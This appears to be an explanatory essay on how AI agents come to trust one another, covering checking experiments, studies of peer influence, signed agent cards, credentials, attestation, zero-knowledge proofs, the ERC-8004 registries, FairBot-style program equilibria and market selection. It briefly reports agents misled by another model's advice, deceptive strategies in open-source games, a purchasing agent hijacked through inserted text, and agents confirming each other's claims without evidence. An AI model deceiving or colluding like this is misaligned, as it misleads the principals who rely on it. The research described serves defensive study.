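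Every agent starts with four coins. In each round it can pass, pay a coin to see another agent's puzzle and solve it, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees all the survivors, while a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. An agent that escapes scores its remaining coins, and one that dies scores nothing.

Three of the agents run on the model under test. The fourth, D, is a script that gives right or wrong answers on a fixed schedule. The other agents aren't told when D is wrong, so they can only infer it, for instance when two agents vouch for different answers or a volunteer dies.

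Some models check more than others whatever their partners do, so Chen compares each model with a version of itself that has no memory of earlier games. The experiment covered six models, with at least 50 games each for the memoryless version and five runs with a D that was always right. It also included ten runs of eleven games for each of five schedules of failure. The table counts checks by the whole team, since no single agent could make six.

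| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Checks, D always right | Checks, D wrong in the first game only | Share aimed at D, no memory | Share aimed at D, D wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 | 3% | 28% |
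| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 | 14% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 | 26% | 22% |

When D was reliable, four models cut their checking by roughly 60 to 85 per cent. Claude Opus, for example, went from 4.9 checks per game to 1.3. GPT-5.4-mini reduced its checking less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly at all.

The models could also lose trust they had already formed. When D was right for three games and then wrong for two, Opus averaged 2.5 checks per game instead of 1.3. After a single early failure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed a much larger share of their checks at D. The two Claude models still spread their checks across the team as before, which Chen interprets as suspicion of everyone.

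The timing of failures also mattered. When D failed in the first two games, Sonnet aimed 57 per cent of its later checks at D, but only 24 per cent when the failures came in games one and five. For Opus, the figures were 53 and 37 per cent. Chen suggests that the agents remember the past as a simple story, in which two failures in a row mean "D is unreliable". A plain count of failures would be the same for both records, and a count that discounts old evidence would give the later failure more weight. The agents' response may still be partly sensible. If a partner can switch between good and bad states, as ElSalamouny and colleagues assume, consecutive failures are better evidence of a bad state than scattered ones.

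Gemini 2.5 Flash's caution greatly reduced its survival. Across the schedules with failures, it made 5.6 checks per game, volunteered least often and survived only 44 per cent of the time. Rounds in which nobody volunteered caused 99 per cent of its deaths, and wrong passwords caused 1 per cent. GPT-5.1 made 1.9 checks, survived 84 per cent of the time and had the highest score under every schedule. The ranking of the models between these two changed with the conditions. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.1 when D was reliable but dropped to near the bottom when D failed repeatedly, while Sonnet declined less. Chen concludes that no single trust policy is best, and that requiring agents to check as much as possible is not a safety policy.

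### How well the evidence supports the reading

The main measure counts checks on all teammates, although the experiment varied only D's reliability. Multiplying the average number of checks by the average share aimed at D gives a rough estimate of the checks on D. Opus dropped 3.5 checks per game, of which only about one was on D. GPT-5.1 dropped 2.4, of which about 0.14 were on D. Most of the dropped checks were on other copies of the same model.

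Chen replies that a model that had only learned to save coins would have checked less regardless of what D did, whereas these models checked more when D failed. Greater skill at the puzzles would not explain the difference either, because the puzzles were equally easy in every condition. The memoryless comparison controls for each model's natural caution. Another objection is that the models stopped checking simply because their stored summaries contained instructions to stop. Chen replies that trust based on experience consists of recording a partner's history and acting on it.

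These replies show that the partner's history matters, but the result looks more like trust in a team than trust in D. The paper also cites the agents' own reasoning as evidence. In its example, an Opus agent describes a "perfectly reliable coordination pattern" in which everyone escapes in one round, which is again about the team.

The split between suspecting the culprit and suspecting everyone holds only after a single failure. When D failed twice in a row at the start, both Claude models aimed more than half their checks at D. After one early failure, Sonnet made the same total number of checks as with a perfect partner, so it is hard to say that it re-checked the whole team. The amount of checking also depended on when the failures came. Sonnet made 2.1 checks per game and Opus 2.2 or 2.3, whether D failed in games one and two or in games one and five. When D failed in games four and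 five, after a good start, Sonnet made 2.9 and Opus 2.5. Chen warns that a burst of failures can leave agents checking too much for a long time. For these models, that warning has some support when the burst interrupts a good record, but little when it comes at the start.

The samples are small, and Chen describes the comparisons between models as descriptive. Chen also reports GPT-5.4-mini's fall in checking inconsistently, as statistically distinguishable from zero in a table but not distinguishable in the appendix. The puzzles involve arithmetic with one- and two-digit numbers, so a check almost certainly reveals the truth, while checks on a purchase are often less conclusive. D also follows a script and cannot respond to being checked. Developers have since released newer versions of these models.

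The finding about indecision depends most on the rules of the game. An agent cannot check and volunteer in the same round, and the team loses a member in any round when everyone checks, so a check often loses the team far more than the one coin spent on it. If waiting carried no penalty and a wrong password killed everybody, Gemini 2.5 Flash might have done best. Indecision caused most of every model's deaths, even for GPT-5.1, at 68 per cent. With only six models, it is also hard to tell whether Flash checked too much or was reluctant to commit. Chen acknowledges that the scores apply to one payoff structure and presents the policy conclusions as unvalidated implications.

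### Accepting claims too readily

Other experiments have found the opposite fault. Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, gave small open models quiz questions together with other agents' answers. If a model is right on a share p of questions when it works alone, keeps a share R of those right answers after seeing the others, and corrects a share U of its wrong ones, its new accuracy is

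p × R + (1 − p) × U

A model that gets 60 out of 100 questions right, then keeps 70 per cent of those answers and corrects 20 per cent of its errors, ends up with 50 right answers (42 kept and 8 corrected). The models Song and colleagues tested typically lost more right answers than they gained.

Qwen 2.5 14B was more likely to give up a right answer for a plausible wrong one when the peers suggesting it had always agreed with it before. It kept 54 per cent of its right answers in that case, compared with 67.5 per cent when the peers had always disagreed with it. Past agreement is poor evidence of reliability, since two agents may agree because they make the same mistakes.

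Small models also make little use of better evidence. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) showed models five rounds in which one peer was always right and another always wrong, then swapped the peers' roles for the final question. A model that relied on the record should have followed the previously correct peer to a wrong answer. Yet accuracy changed little, and sometimes rose, so the models had largely ignored the record. When both peers were wrong, one model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 73 to 5.4 per cent, although a version trained without peers got 65 per cent.

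One model's accuracy on coding problems rose from 50 to 76 per cent, without further training, when it was made to assess its peers from their history before seeing the new question or their answers. A purchasing program could similarly score a supplier before reading the supplier's latest message.

Larger and newer models are also vulnerable to misleading advice. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, on 24 tasks that involved finding a safe website, choosing an online listing or selecting a software repair. Misleading advice from another model lowered their success rate by 41 percentage points on average, and by 46 in online buying. Honest advice raised it by 20 points.

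Yet when Robinson and colleagues asked the models to rate the proposed actions, the models generally rated harmful ones negative and helpful ones positive. They could tell good advice from bad but did not act on it. An added program then used these ratings to keep a running estimate of how helpful the adviser was. With this program, the models did about as well with misleading advice as with none, and kept most of the benefit of honest advice. The study had only four to ten tasks of each kind. Its adviser also always knew the right answer, and a less well-informed one might do less harm.

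The label on an answer's source can influence a model even when it carries no information about accuracy. In Bajaj and Tiganj's *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), four models answered yes-or-no questions after seeing answers attributed to others. Those answers were right half the time, whatever their source. On reading questions, the models followed a unanimous wrong answer from nine "experts" in 37 per cent of cases, and from nine "LLMs" in 16 per cent. They trusted other language models less than human experts, even though the answers attributed to each were equally accurate.

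According to work cited in *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026), more trust between agents makes them more successful at tasks but also leads them to expose and permit more than they should. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) describes a similar weakness in that year's agent incidents, where agents confirmed one another's claims without observing anything new, so their growing agreement added no evidence.

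### Checking the wrong things

An agent that checks its partner often may still check badly. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) compared models' choices with the best possible ones in 324 scenarios, each with three decisions about relying on, checking or helping a partner. The scenarios state every probability and price, so the researchers could calculate each action's total expected cost, assuming the best possible decisions afterwards. By this standard, a check is worthwhile only if its result could improve later decisions enough to outweigh its price.

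GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions optimally in 97 per cent of the scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 62 per cent. Sonnet bought a test in 29 of 32 scenarios where the best choice was not to test a partner. In one of these scenarios, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced later losses by only 0.046. Across all models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary tests would have had no value even if they were free, because the result could not improve any later decision. Some models also skipped useful tests, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which did so in 8 of 42 cases.

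Agents can also learn about a partner from ordinary work. In a route-planning scenario, reserving two advisers' routes costs slightly less at first than relying on one adviser, but it reveals only whether at least one route worked. Relying on one adviser shows whether that adviser was right, which makes later decisions cheaper. Sonnet and Haiku reserved both routes for the immediate saving. A manufacturer makes the same mistake if it mixes two suppliers' parts in one bin and then can't tell whose part was faulty. In seven matched pairs of scenarios, Sonnet always bought the worthwhile test when one was available, but never divided the work in the way that would have given it the same information.

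Better estimates alone did not solve the problem. When Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities of each partner's condition, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones. Chu and Huang conclude that how often an agent checks is a poor measure of its calibration. This also weakens the inference that agents that check less have better-founded trust. Their test is limited too, because real suppliers do not publish their failure rates and the study ran each scenario only once per model.

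### When maximal checking is right

Chen's claim about maximal checking is correct for most pump orders. If 2 per cent of a supplier's batches are faulty, each inspection costs 100 but prevents an expected loss of only 40. The claim is also correct where delay is dangerous, the condition Chen attaches to it.

A good record does not justify skipping checks when a missed error costs far more than a check. If the parts went into hospital ventilators and a missed fault cost 1,000,000, the threshold for skipping an inspection would fall to 0.01 per cent. By the beta method, a supplier would need 9,999 good batches in a row to get below that threshold, which no realistic record would show. Chu and Huang also accept that severe losses can justify checking a reliable partner.

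Checking everything is also right when checks use almost no resources and cause no delay. A purchasing program can compare each invoice with its order in a fraction of a second, so it has no reason to check only a sample.

Checking can become more important when one agent hands work to another. Pranav V and colleagues give the example of a mistaken assumption in a software design, which does little harm while agents are still discussing the design but more once another agent has written code that depends on it. It can therefore make sense to check every handover even when it would not make sense to check every message. The checker also needs evidence of its own, because if it only compares the code with the same faulty design, it will approve code that matches the design no matter how many times it checks.

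## What one agent can prove to another about itself

An inspection costs the pump manufacturer 100 because the manufacturer does the work itself. The supplier's agent could take over some of that work by sending evidence about itself that is cheap to verify and hard to fake. Such evidence can support five claims, listed from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence | Who can check it | What it leaves open |
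|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds this key | A digital signature | Anyone who has the right public key | Whether the holder is honest or competent |
| Who authorised the agent, and within what limits | A credential signed by the principal | Anyone who accepts the principal's key | Whether the agent uses its authority well |
| Which software is running | A statement signed by the processor | Anyone who trusts the chipmaker and knows the software | What the software will do |
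| That a computation is correct | A second run, or a zero-knowledge proof | For a second run, anyone with the program and inputs; for a proof, anyone who receives it | Whether the inputs were true |
| How the agent will behave | A mathematical proof about its code | Anyone who can read the code | Whether this code is the code in use |

### Who holds this key

A digital signature depends on two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The supplier's agent keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature for a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. If somebody changes the delivery time from three weeks to two along the way, the check fails.

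A2A (Agent2Agent) is an open protocol that lets agents from different vendors work together. Each agent that offers a service publishes an Agent Card, a document listing its identity, skills, web address and login requirements. Agents don't have to share their plans, memory or tools, so the card may be most of what a buyer's agent knows about a new supplier. According to AG2's *Card Signing*, documentation for an agent-building toolkit, someone with a forged card could send the buyer's requests to another computer, drop the login requirement or advertise skills the real agent lacks.

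A signature protects the card against this. The Agentic AI Foundation describes the procedure in version 1.0 of the protocol:

1. The supplier's software puts the card into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no stray spaces, so that the same content always gives the same text.
2. It signs that text and attaches the name of the key and a web address for the public key.
3. The buyer's agent fetches the public key, puts the card it received into the same standard form and checks the signature.

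A forger can follow the same three steps with a key and a web address of its own, and the signature will be valid. The buyer therefore needs an independent reason to accept the key. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* recommends a policy that covers which issuers to accept, how to obtain their keys and what to do when an issuer withdraws one. Signing is also optional in A2A, so a forger can leave the signature off. A buyer's agent should reject an unsigned card from a supplier that normally signs.

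Anyone can also copy a genuine card and present it as their own. A draft standard on the website of the IETF, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, therefore requires the presenter to prove that it holds the matching private key. Usually, the buyer sends a new random number and the supplier's agent signs it with that key. An impostor can't reuse a signature recorded from an earlier exchange because the number is different each time.

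The manufacturer learns nothing about the parts from any of this. Suppose half the workshops in a market harden their parts properly, and all of them sign their cards. After the manufacturer checks a workshop's signature, the chance that the workshop is good is still 50 per cent, because good and bad workshops pass the check equally often. Suppose instead that an auditor inspects workshops and signs certificates for those that pass, and that 90 per cent of good workshops pass but only 20 per cent of bad ones. A workshop with a certificate then has a 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.10), or 82 per cent, chance of being good. All of the improvement comes from the inspection, since the signature only shows that the certificate came from the auditor.

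A signature is still useful because it connects one deal to the next. If the supplier signed its last 50 orders with the same key and delivered 48 of them, the buyer knows that this record belongs to whoever holds the key now.

### Who authorised the agent

The supplier also doesn't know whether the purchasing agent is allowed to commit the manufacturer to anything. The manufacturer can settle this with a credential for delegated authority, a signed statement that the agent with a given public key may buy machined parts, for at most 7,000 an order, until the end of the year. The supplier's agent checks the manufacturer's signature, compares the order with each limit, and has the purchasing agent sign a random number to prove it holds the private key that matches the public key in the credential.

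Authority can also pass down a chain. If the purchasing agent hands the search for castings to another agent, it can sign a second credential for up to 2,000. The supplier then checks both credentials and refuses the order if the second grants anything the first does not.

A limit on total spending is harder to enforce. If the manufacturer means 7,000 to be the agent's total budget, the agent could show the same credential to ten suppliers and place an order for 7,000 with each. Every supplier would see a valid credential, and the manufacturer would owe 70,000. Enforcing the total requires a shared record of what the agent has already spent, kept, for instance, by the manufacturer's bank. Withdrawing a credential raises a similar difficulty, because a supplier that checks for withdrawals once a day may accept an order several hours after the credential was withdrawn.

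A valid credential doesn't show that an order is sensible. Someone who gets a purchasing agent to follow inserted text can make it sign a bad order within its limits, and the order will pass all the supplier's checks. Whether the supplier accepts such credentials depends on who issues and recognises them.

### Which software is running

Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that is meant to keep even the machine's owner from reading or changing what runs inside. When software loads there, the processor computes the software's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character of it changes. The processor then signs this hash, together with a random number from the buyer, using a key that the chipmaker has certified. The buyer's agent checks the certificate and the number and compares the hash with the one it expects. This procedure, called attestation,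 gives the buyer a reason to believe the version number that a supplier's agent discloses.

The buyer can learn from a hash which program the supplier is running, but not what the program does. The hash is therefore useful only if someone the buyer trusts has examined that program.

Attestation may also miss the most important part of an agent, its language model. If the supplier's agent sends its questions to a model on another company's servers, attestation of the supplier's machine covers only the program that sends them. In the discussion thread on *ERC-8004*, a proposed standard for registering agents, a developer raised the related objection that neither it nor A2A includes the language model in an agent's signature, although agents can behave very differently with different models. Attestation also misses instructions and memories that the agent loads after the processor has computed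 the hash, unless the software records those too.

The buyer also has to trust the chipmaker, and the chip has to resist tampering by a supplier that can open the machine. Researchers have broken several such designs, so attestation is weaker evidence when the supplier has much to gain from cheating.

### That a computation is correct

The simplest way to check a computation is to run it again. If the supplier's agent claims its scheduling program gives a delivery time of three weeks, a validator can run the program on the same data. This works well for ordinary programs but less well for language models, which usually choose words partly at random. Even with the randomness fixed, two kinds of chip may round numbers differently and produce different text. The validator then needs the same setup, or a rule for how much difference to tolerate.

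In a comment on *ERC-8004*, the company AgentChain describes a system that avoids the waste of running every job twice by repeating work only when someone disputes it. The worker puts down a deposit and returns its result, which anyone may challenge for a limited time. In a dispute, the two sides repeatedly divide the computation into parts and pick the first part on which they disagree, until they reach a single step that is easy to check. The loser forfeits its deposit. According to the company, 4 billion steps take 11 rounds. That is right if each round divides the disputed part into eight, because ten rounds would then cover only about 1.07 billion steps.

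Someone still has to notice the bad results. Suppose a worker saves 200 by making up a result, and other agents re-run 5 per cent of jobs at random. By the formula for the inspection game, being caught must cost the worker more than 3,800 to deter it, so a deposit of 1,000 would not be enough.

A zero-knowledge proof lets the supplier show that a computation is correct without anyone repeating it or seeing its private data. In many such systems, the supplier's software first turns the computation into polynomials, formulas built from powers of a variable, that match only if every step is right. It must commit to these polynomials before it learns the random point at which they will be checked. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. With a degree of one million and 2^128 possible points, a wrong computation would pass with probability below 10^−32. The software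 also adds random numbers to hide the private data.

The supplier could use this to prove that its confidential accounts show more cash than debts. It could also prove that a particular language model produced a particular answer, a technique known as zkML. Producing the proof takes far more computing than the original calculation, so it is expensive for large models. The proof also doesn't show that the inputs are true, so a supplier that entered a false bank balance in its accounts could still produce a valid proof.

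### Three registries on a blockchain

ERC-8004 combines several of these methods. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) first drafted it as an extension of A2A for agents in different organisations that have no reason to trust each other yet. It uses the blockchain Ethereum, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly so that no single one can rewrite it. Its three registries record who an agent is, what its clients say about it, and whether independent validators checked its work (Singh, 2026). The standard does not cover payments or pricing (Biometric Update, *No trust required with 8004, a new Ethereum protocol for trustless agents*).

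Ethereum's *ERC-8004* specification describes an identity registry that gives each agent a number linked to a file with its name, description and web addresses. The number is a token that its owner can sell. A supplier with 480 successes in 500 orders could therefore sell its identity, along with that record, to a fraudster. The ledger shows the sale, so a buyer's agent can check for one and discount orders completed before it.

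In the reputation registry, clients give agents a score from 0 to 100. An agent that accepts a job is expected to sign an authorisation for the client to rate it. The authorisation specifies both parties, an expiry date and a limit on the number of ratings, and the registry refuses any rating that breaks these conditions. It can enforce the limit because it records every rating the client has given, a shared count that a purchasing credential lacks. But an agent that plans to cheat has a reason not to sign, so a client should ask for the authorisation before paying.

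The registry can report an agent's average score and number of ratings, so a buyer can tell a long record from a short one. According to the specification, fake identities can still inflate a reputation. The specification leaves it to other services to work out which reviewers are credible.

The validation registry records independent checks. An agent's owner names a validator and links to the data the validator needs, and the validator answers with a number from 0 to 100. Re-execution, zkML and attestation all fit this format. The supplier chooses both the validator and the job, so it could submit its ten best jobs to a friendly validator and build up a perfect average. The buyer can reduce this risk by counting only validators it trusts and agreeing in advance which job the validator will check.

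Ethereum acknowledges that the standard can tie a registration file to an agent but can't guarantee that the advertised capabilities work or are harmless. The registries make evidence easier to find and harder to erase, but the buyer still has to decide how much weight to give it.

### Evidence about the parts themselves

The four kinds of evidence so far concern keys, software and data, but the manufacturer wants hard metal. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026) describes the same gap in a call for research proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Encryption and similar tools let digital industries flourish, but they do not extend into the physical world.

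The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI) announced in November 2026 that it would work on this problem with a £2.4 million grant from ARIA. In its example, which is similar to the pump order, a supplier's agent claims that its component meets the specification, its carbon footprint is low and its finances are stable, but the records behind these claims are confidential. Human auditors examine such records today, but CCTI considers this too slow and expensive for agents that negotiate at scale. It plans to develop attestations that tie data to its source, and proofs that combine these attestations without disclosing the data. It also wants agents to be able to prove their reasoning to each other.

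In the pump order, a sensor in the furnace could sign its temperature readings. The supplier's agent could then prove that a batch stayed hot enough for long enough, without revealing the exact recipe to a customer that also buys from its rivals. This would be much better evidence than a signed promise. However, the workshop could still heat one batch and ship another, or move the sensor to a different furnace, so the method also needs a link between the readings and the parts. CCTI's hypothesis is that such proofs will let agents reach agreements that would otherwise fail. ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals*, part of the programme that funds CCTI, likewise treats new ways of establishing trust across the digital and physical worlds as fundamental research.

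### Programs that read each other

The strongest claim is about what an agent will do next. Suppose the manufacturer must decide whether to pay at the same moment the supplier decides whether to ship, and neither can see the other's choice first. The results below use the figures from the pump order.

| | The supplier ships | The supplier does not ship |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer pays | Buyer +3,000, supplier +4,000 | Buyer −7,000, supplier +7,000 |
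| The buyer does not pay | Buyer +10,000, supplier −3,000 | Buyer 0, supplier 0 |

Each side earns more by withholding its payment or goods, whatever the other does, so two selfish agents both gain nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which paying or shipping counts as cooperating and withholding counts as defecting.

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version of the game in which each player submits a program that can read the other's source code. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) explains that both players can submit a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against anything else. Two copies of this program cooperate. If the supplier submits a cheating program instead, the buyer's program detects the difference and does not pay, so the supplier gets at most 0 instead of 4,000. Neither player can gain by switching programs, so the pair is a program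 equilibrium.

Cooperation that depends on identical source code breaks easily. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding even a comment to one copy of a program will make the other defect against it, so programs that two firms wrote separately would never cooperate.

A program could instead simulate the other program to see what it does, but if both do this, the simulations never end. One remedy is for each program to cooperate without running a simulation in, say, 5 per cent of cases, and otherwise to copy what the other does in the simulation. The chain then ends after about 20 simulations on average, although a program that always defects still receives cooperation one time in 20. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, consider simulation-based programs relatively robust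 because such programs respond in the same way to any two programs that behave the same.

### FairBot and the proof that it cooperates

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) replace simulation with proof. Their program FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can express statements about programs. If those axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

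The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual defection seems as consistent as mutual cooperation. Löb's theorem implies that they cooperate. It states that if Peano arithmetic proves □P → P, where □P means "Peano arithmetic proves P", then it also proves P.

The short proof takes P to be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot":

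1. If P has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. Peano arithmetic can verify this from FairBot's code, so it proves □P → P.
2. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves P.
3. FairBot therefore finds a proof of P, and cooperates.

This version uses the fact that both programs are the same. For two separately written FairBots, let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B "the second cooperates with the first". Their code gives

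□A → B and □B → A

A proof of "A and B" gives a proof of each, so □(A and B) → (A and B). Löb's theorem then gives "A and B", and both agents cooperate.

Löb's theorem looks like a trick because it turns a conditional statement into an unconditional one. Its proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose L has a proof. Then Peano arithmetic proves "if L is provable, then P", and it also proves □L, the statement that L is provable, so it proves P. This gives □L → □P. The theorem assumes □P → P, so □L → P. This is equivalent to L, so Peano arithmetic proves L. It therefore also proves □L, and P follows.

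*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also examines whether either side could gain by replacing its FairBot. If the supplier switched to a program that defects, the buyer's FairBot would find no proof that the supplier cooperates and would not pay, leaving the supplier with 0 instead of 4,000.

Unlike programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, FairBots can cooperate with each other when they are written in different programming languages and, in many cases, even when they use different axioms. FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody, which Barasz and colleagues regard as a waste. They prefer PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but takes advantage of a program that cooperates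 unconditionally.

Barasz and colleagues defend this by comparing such a program to a cold virus, which could mutate and make people sicker but doesn't, and to which nobody feels they owe anything in return. The comparison fits the pump order badly, because the unconditional cooperator there is a firm whose software pays every supplier. PrudentBot would take the firm's 7,000 and ship nothing. It protects its owner well, but the firm that trusted it would call it untrustworthy. A buyer that can read a supplier's code should therefore check how the code treats buyers that can't read it.

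### What it takes to find the proofs

FairBot, as described, may search for a proof forever. A bounded version checks only proofs up to a fixed length, and a bounded form of Löb's theorem guarantees that two such programs still cooperate if the limit is high enough. But with 50 symbols there are about 10^170 possible texts of 100 characters, so a program that tries them one by one will never finish in practice. Barasz and colleagues list such computations among the artificial features of their setup, along with the perfectly reliable exchange of source code. They conclude that their theorems show that this kind of cooperation is possible, but not that it is practical.

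Finding proofs has become easier since then. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, to prove the outcome of every pairing among eight programs. People wrote some of the proofs, and an agent built on Claude models wrote others. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the supplier's agent could find the proof and send it to the buyer along with its code.

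Language models can also read and write these programs without proving anything. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), models submitted programs to play against each other, and both cooperative and deceptive strategies emerged. A model that reads a rival's program to predict what it will do is relying on judgement, and a cleverly written program may mislead it. A valid proof rules out this kind of error, provided its axioms are sound and the code it describes is the code that actually runs. Attestation could supply evidence for the second condition.

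### The obstacle for successors

An agent may also need to trust a program that does not exist yet, such as its own next version. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this case in a 2013 paper, announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. They called an agent "tiling" if it approves the construction of similar agents, which approve similar ones in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

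Suppose the supplier's agent quotes a delivery date only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the workshop can meet it. The agent now wants to replace itself with a faster version that follows the same rule. It can't foresee every date the new version will quote, so it needs a general assurance that whenever T proves the workshop can meet a date, the workshop really can. If P is the statement that the workshop can meet a particular date, T must prove

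□P → P

for every date. By Löb's theorem, T then proves P for every date, including tomorrow. If T also contains the fact that the workshop needs at least a week, T contradicts itself. From a contradiction a system can prove anything, so the agent's proofs become worthless. An agent that endorses everything its own system proves thereby makes the system inconsistent. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

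The theorem that lets FairBots cooperate thus prevents this agent from approving its successor. FairBot needs □P → P for only one statement, and its own code makes that statement true when it finds a proof. This agent needs □P → P for statements that a proof doesn't make true, such as a claim that the workshop can deliver tomorrow.

The agent could give its successor a weaker system, because an agent can, without contradiction, use a stronger system to justify trusting a weaker one. But the successor would have to give its own successor an even weaker system. An agent that started three levels above the weakest usable system could approve only three generations of successors.

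In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and they sketch proofs for agents that maximise expected utility. They say that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other agent given the chance. This is a demanding standard between firms, because a manufacturer that could edit an honest supplier's agent would probably still make it charge less.

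Their first result concerns an agent that chooses its whole plan of action at once, before it learns anything. They assume that the agent's reward depends only on what it does, not on how it reaches its decisions. A plan that includes self-modification is then worth no more than a plan with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification, so the agent has no reason to change itself. They find this unsatisfying because a single decision settles everything and no part of the agent has to trust another.

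Their second result covers an agent that decides one situation at a time and so can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a button twice, with its memory erased in between, and earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it will press red now and miss the $10. Demski and colleagues have to assume that the agent never falls into such traps, and they admit that they rely too heavily on this assumption. They present their results as preliminary and far from practical advice. The results show a possible way around the Löbian obstacle, but not yet how an agent could judge a successor whose decisions it can't predict.

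### Why the proofs do not reach neural networks

The supplier's agent can identify its language model exactly by publishing the hash of its weights. Attestation can show that this model is running, and zkML can show that it produced a particular answer. None of this shows how the model will answer the next message.

Proofs about FairBot are possible because a logician can reason from the explicit rule in its code to its behaviour against any opponent. A language model's weights are billions of numbers produced by training, and nobody knows how to read a comparable rule out of them. Without such a rule, an analyst would have to consider each possible message individually. A model that distinguishes 100,000 word fragments could receive 10^500 different messages of 100 fragments each. Researchers have proved narrow properties of small networks, for example that a slight change to a certain image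 can't alter the label the network gives it, but they have no general method for proving how a large language model will behave.

Many promises are also hard to state precisely enough to prove. A promise that the agent will never pass the drawings to a rival, for example, would have to cover paraphrases, hints and partial measurements. A proof about the agent's weights alone would not be enough, because its behaviour also depends on its instructions, memory and tools. And many suppliers would refuse to show a customer the code and weights that such a proof needs.

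If the pump manufacturer used FairBot as its purchasing program today, the program would find no proof for any supplier that relies on a language model. It would refuse to deal with all of them, including the trustworthy ones, and the manufacturer would lose 3,000 on every good order the program turned down.

The manufacturer can get proofs about the ordinary software around a model. For example, an engineer can prove that a short program enforces the limit of 700 on advance payments whatever the model writes, and attestation can show that the program is running. The enforced limit would cap the loss on each payment, even though nobody can prove that the model will choose a good supplier.

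## How selection makes a population of agents more or less trustworthy

Even if a buyer can prove little about any one supplier's agent, buyers together influence which agents stay in use. Firms keep the sales agents that make money, copy what works for their rivals and retire the rest. A market can therefore become more or less honest even if no agent in it changes. Researchers call this selection and model it by making strategies that earn more become more common.

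### When honesty spreads

Suppose an honest sales agent earns r from each dealing. An exploiter, which takes the money and delivers nothing, earns t, which is more than r. A buyer knows an agent's past with probability q and refuses any agent it knows to be an exploiter. The honest agent earns r whether or not the buyer knows it. The exploiter earns t only from buyers that don't know it, so its average is

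(1 − q) × t

Honest agents earn more, and so become more common, when r exceeds this amount, which means

q > 1 − r ÷ t

With r = 3 and t = 5, honesty spreads when q is above 0.4. An exploiter averages 2.5 at q = 0.5, which is less than the honest payoff of 3, but 3.5 at q = 0.3. In the pump order, the supplier earns 4,000 by delivering and 7,000 by cheating, so the threshold is about 0.43. If a single fraud brought in ten times the honest profit, the threshold would be 0.9.

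The condition assumes that buyers deal with strangers, which is sensible only if enough sellers are honest. The pump manufacturer needs a 70 per cent chance of delivery, so if fewer than 70 per cent of sellers are honest, it should refuse everyone it doesn't know. Exploiters then earn nothing, while honest agents still sell to buyers that know them, so honesty spreads. Once the honest share passes 70 per cent, buyers accept strangers again. If q is below 0.43, exploiters then start to gain, and their share of the market hovers around 30 per cent. Honesty takes over completely only if q is above 0.43.

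Agents that can easily take new identities lower q, because buyers can't connect a new name to a bad record under an old one. Suppose buyers would recognise an exploiter 60 per cent of the time under its own name, but it makes half its sales under new ones. Then q is only 0.3, and with r = 3 and t = 5 cheating is more profitable than dealing honestly. An unannounced update can lower q in the same way, because the record buyers know belongs to a version that no longer runs.

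Buyers can compensate by giving strangers less business. Suppose an unknown agent gets a share n of the orders that an established honest one gets. An exploiter that renames itself before every sale is always a stranger, so it earns n × t, which is less than r when n is below r ÷ t, or 0.6 in the example. An honest newcomer also gets fewer orders, but only until it has a record.

### Strategies that stop checking

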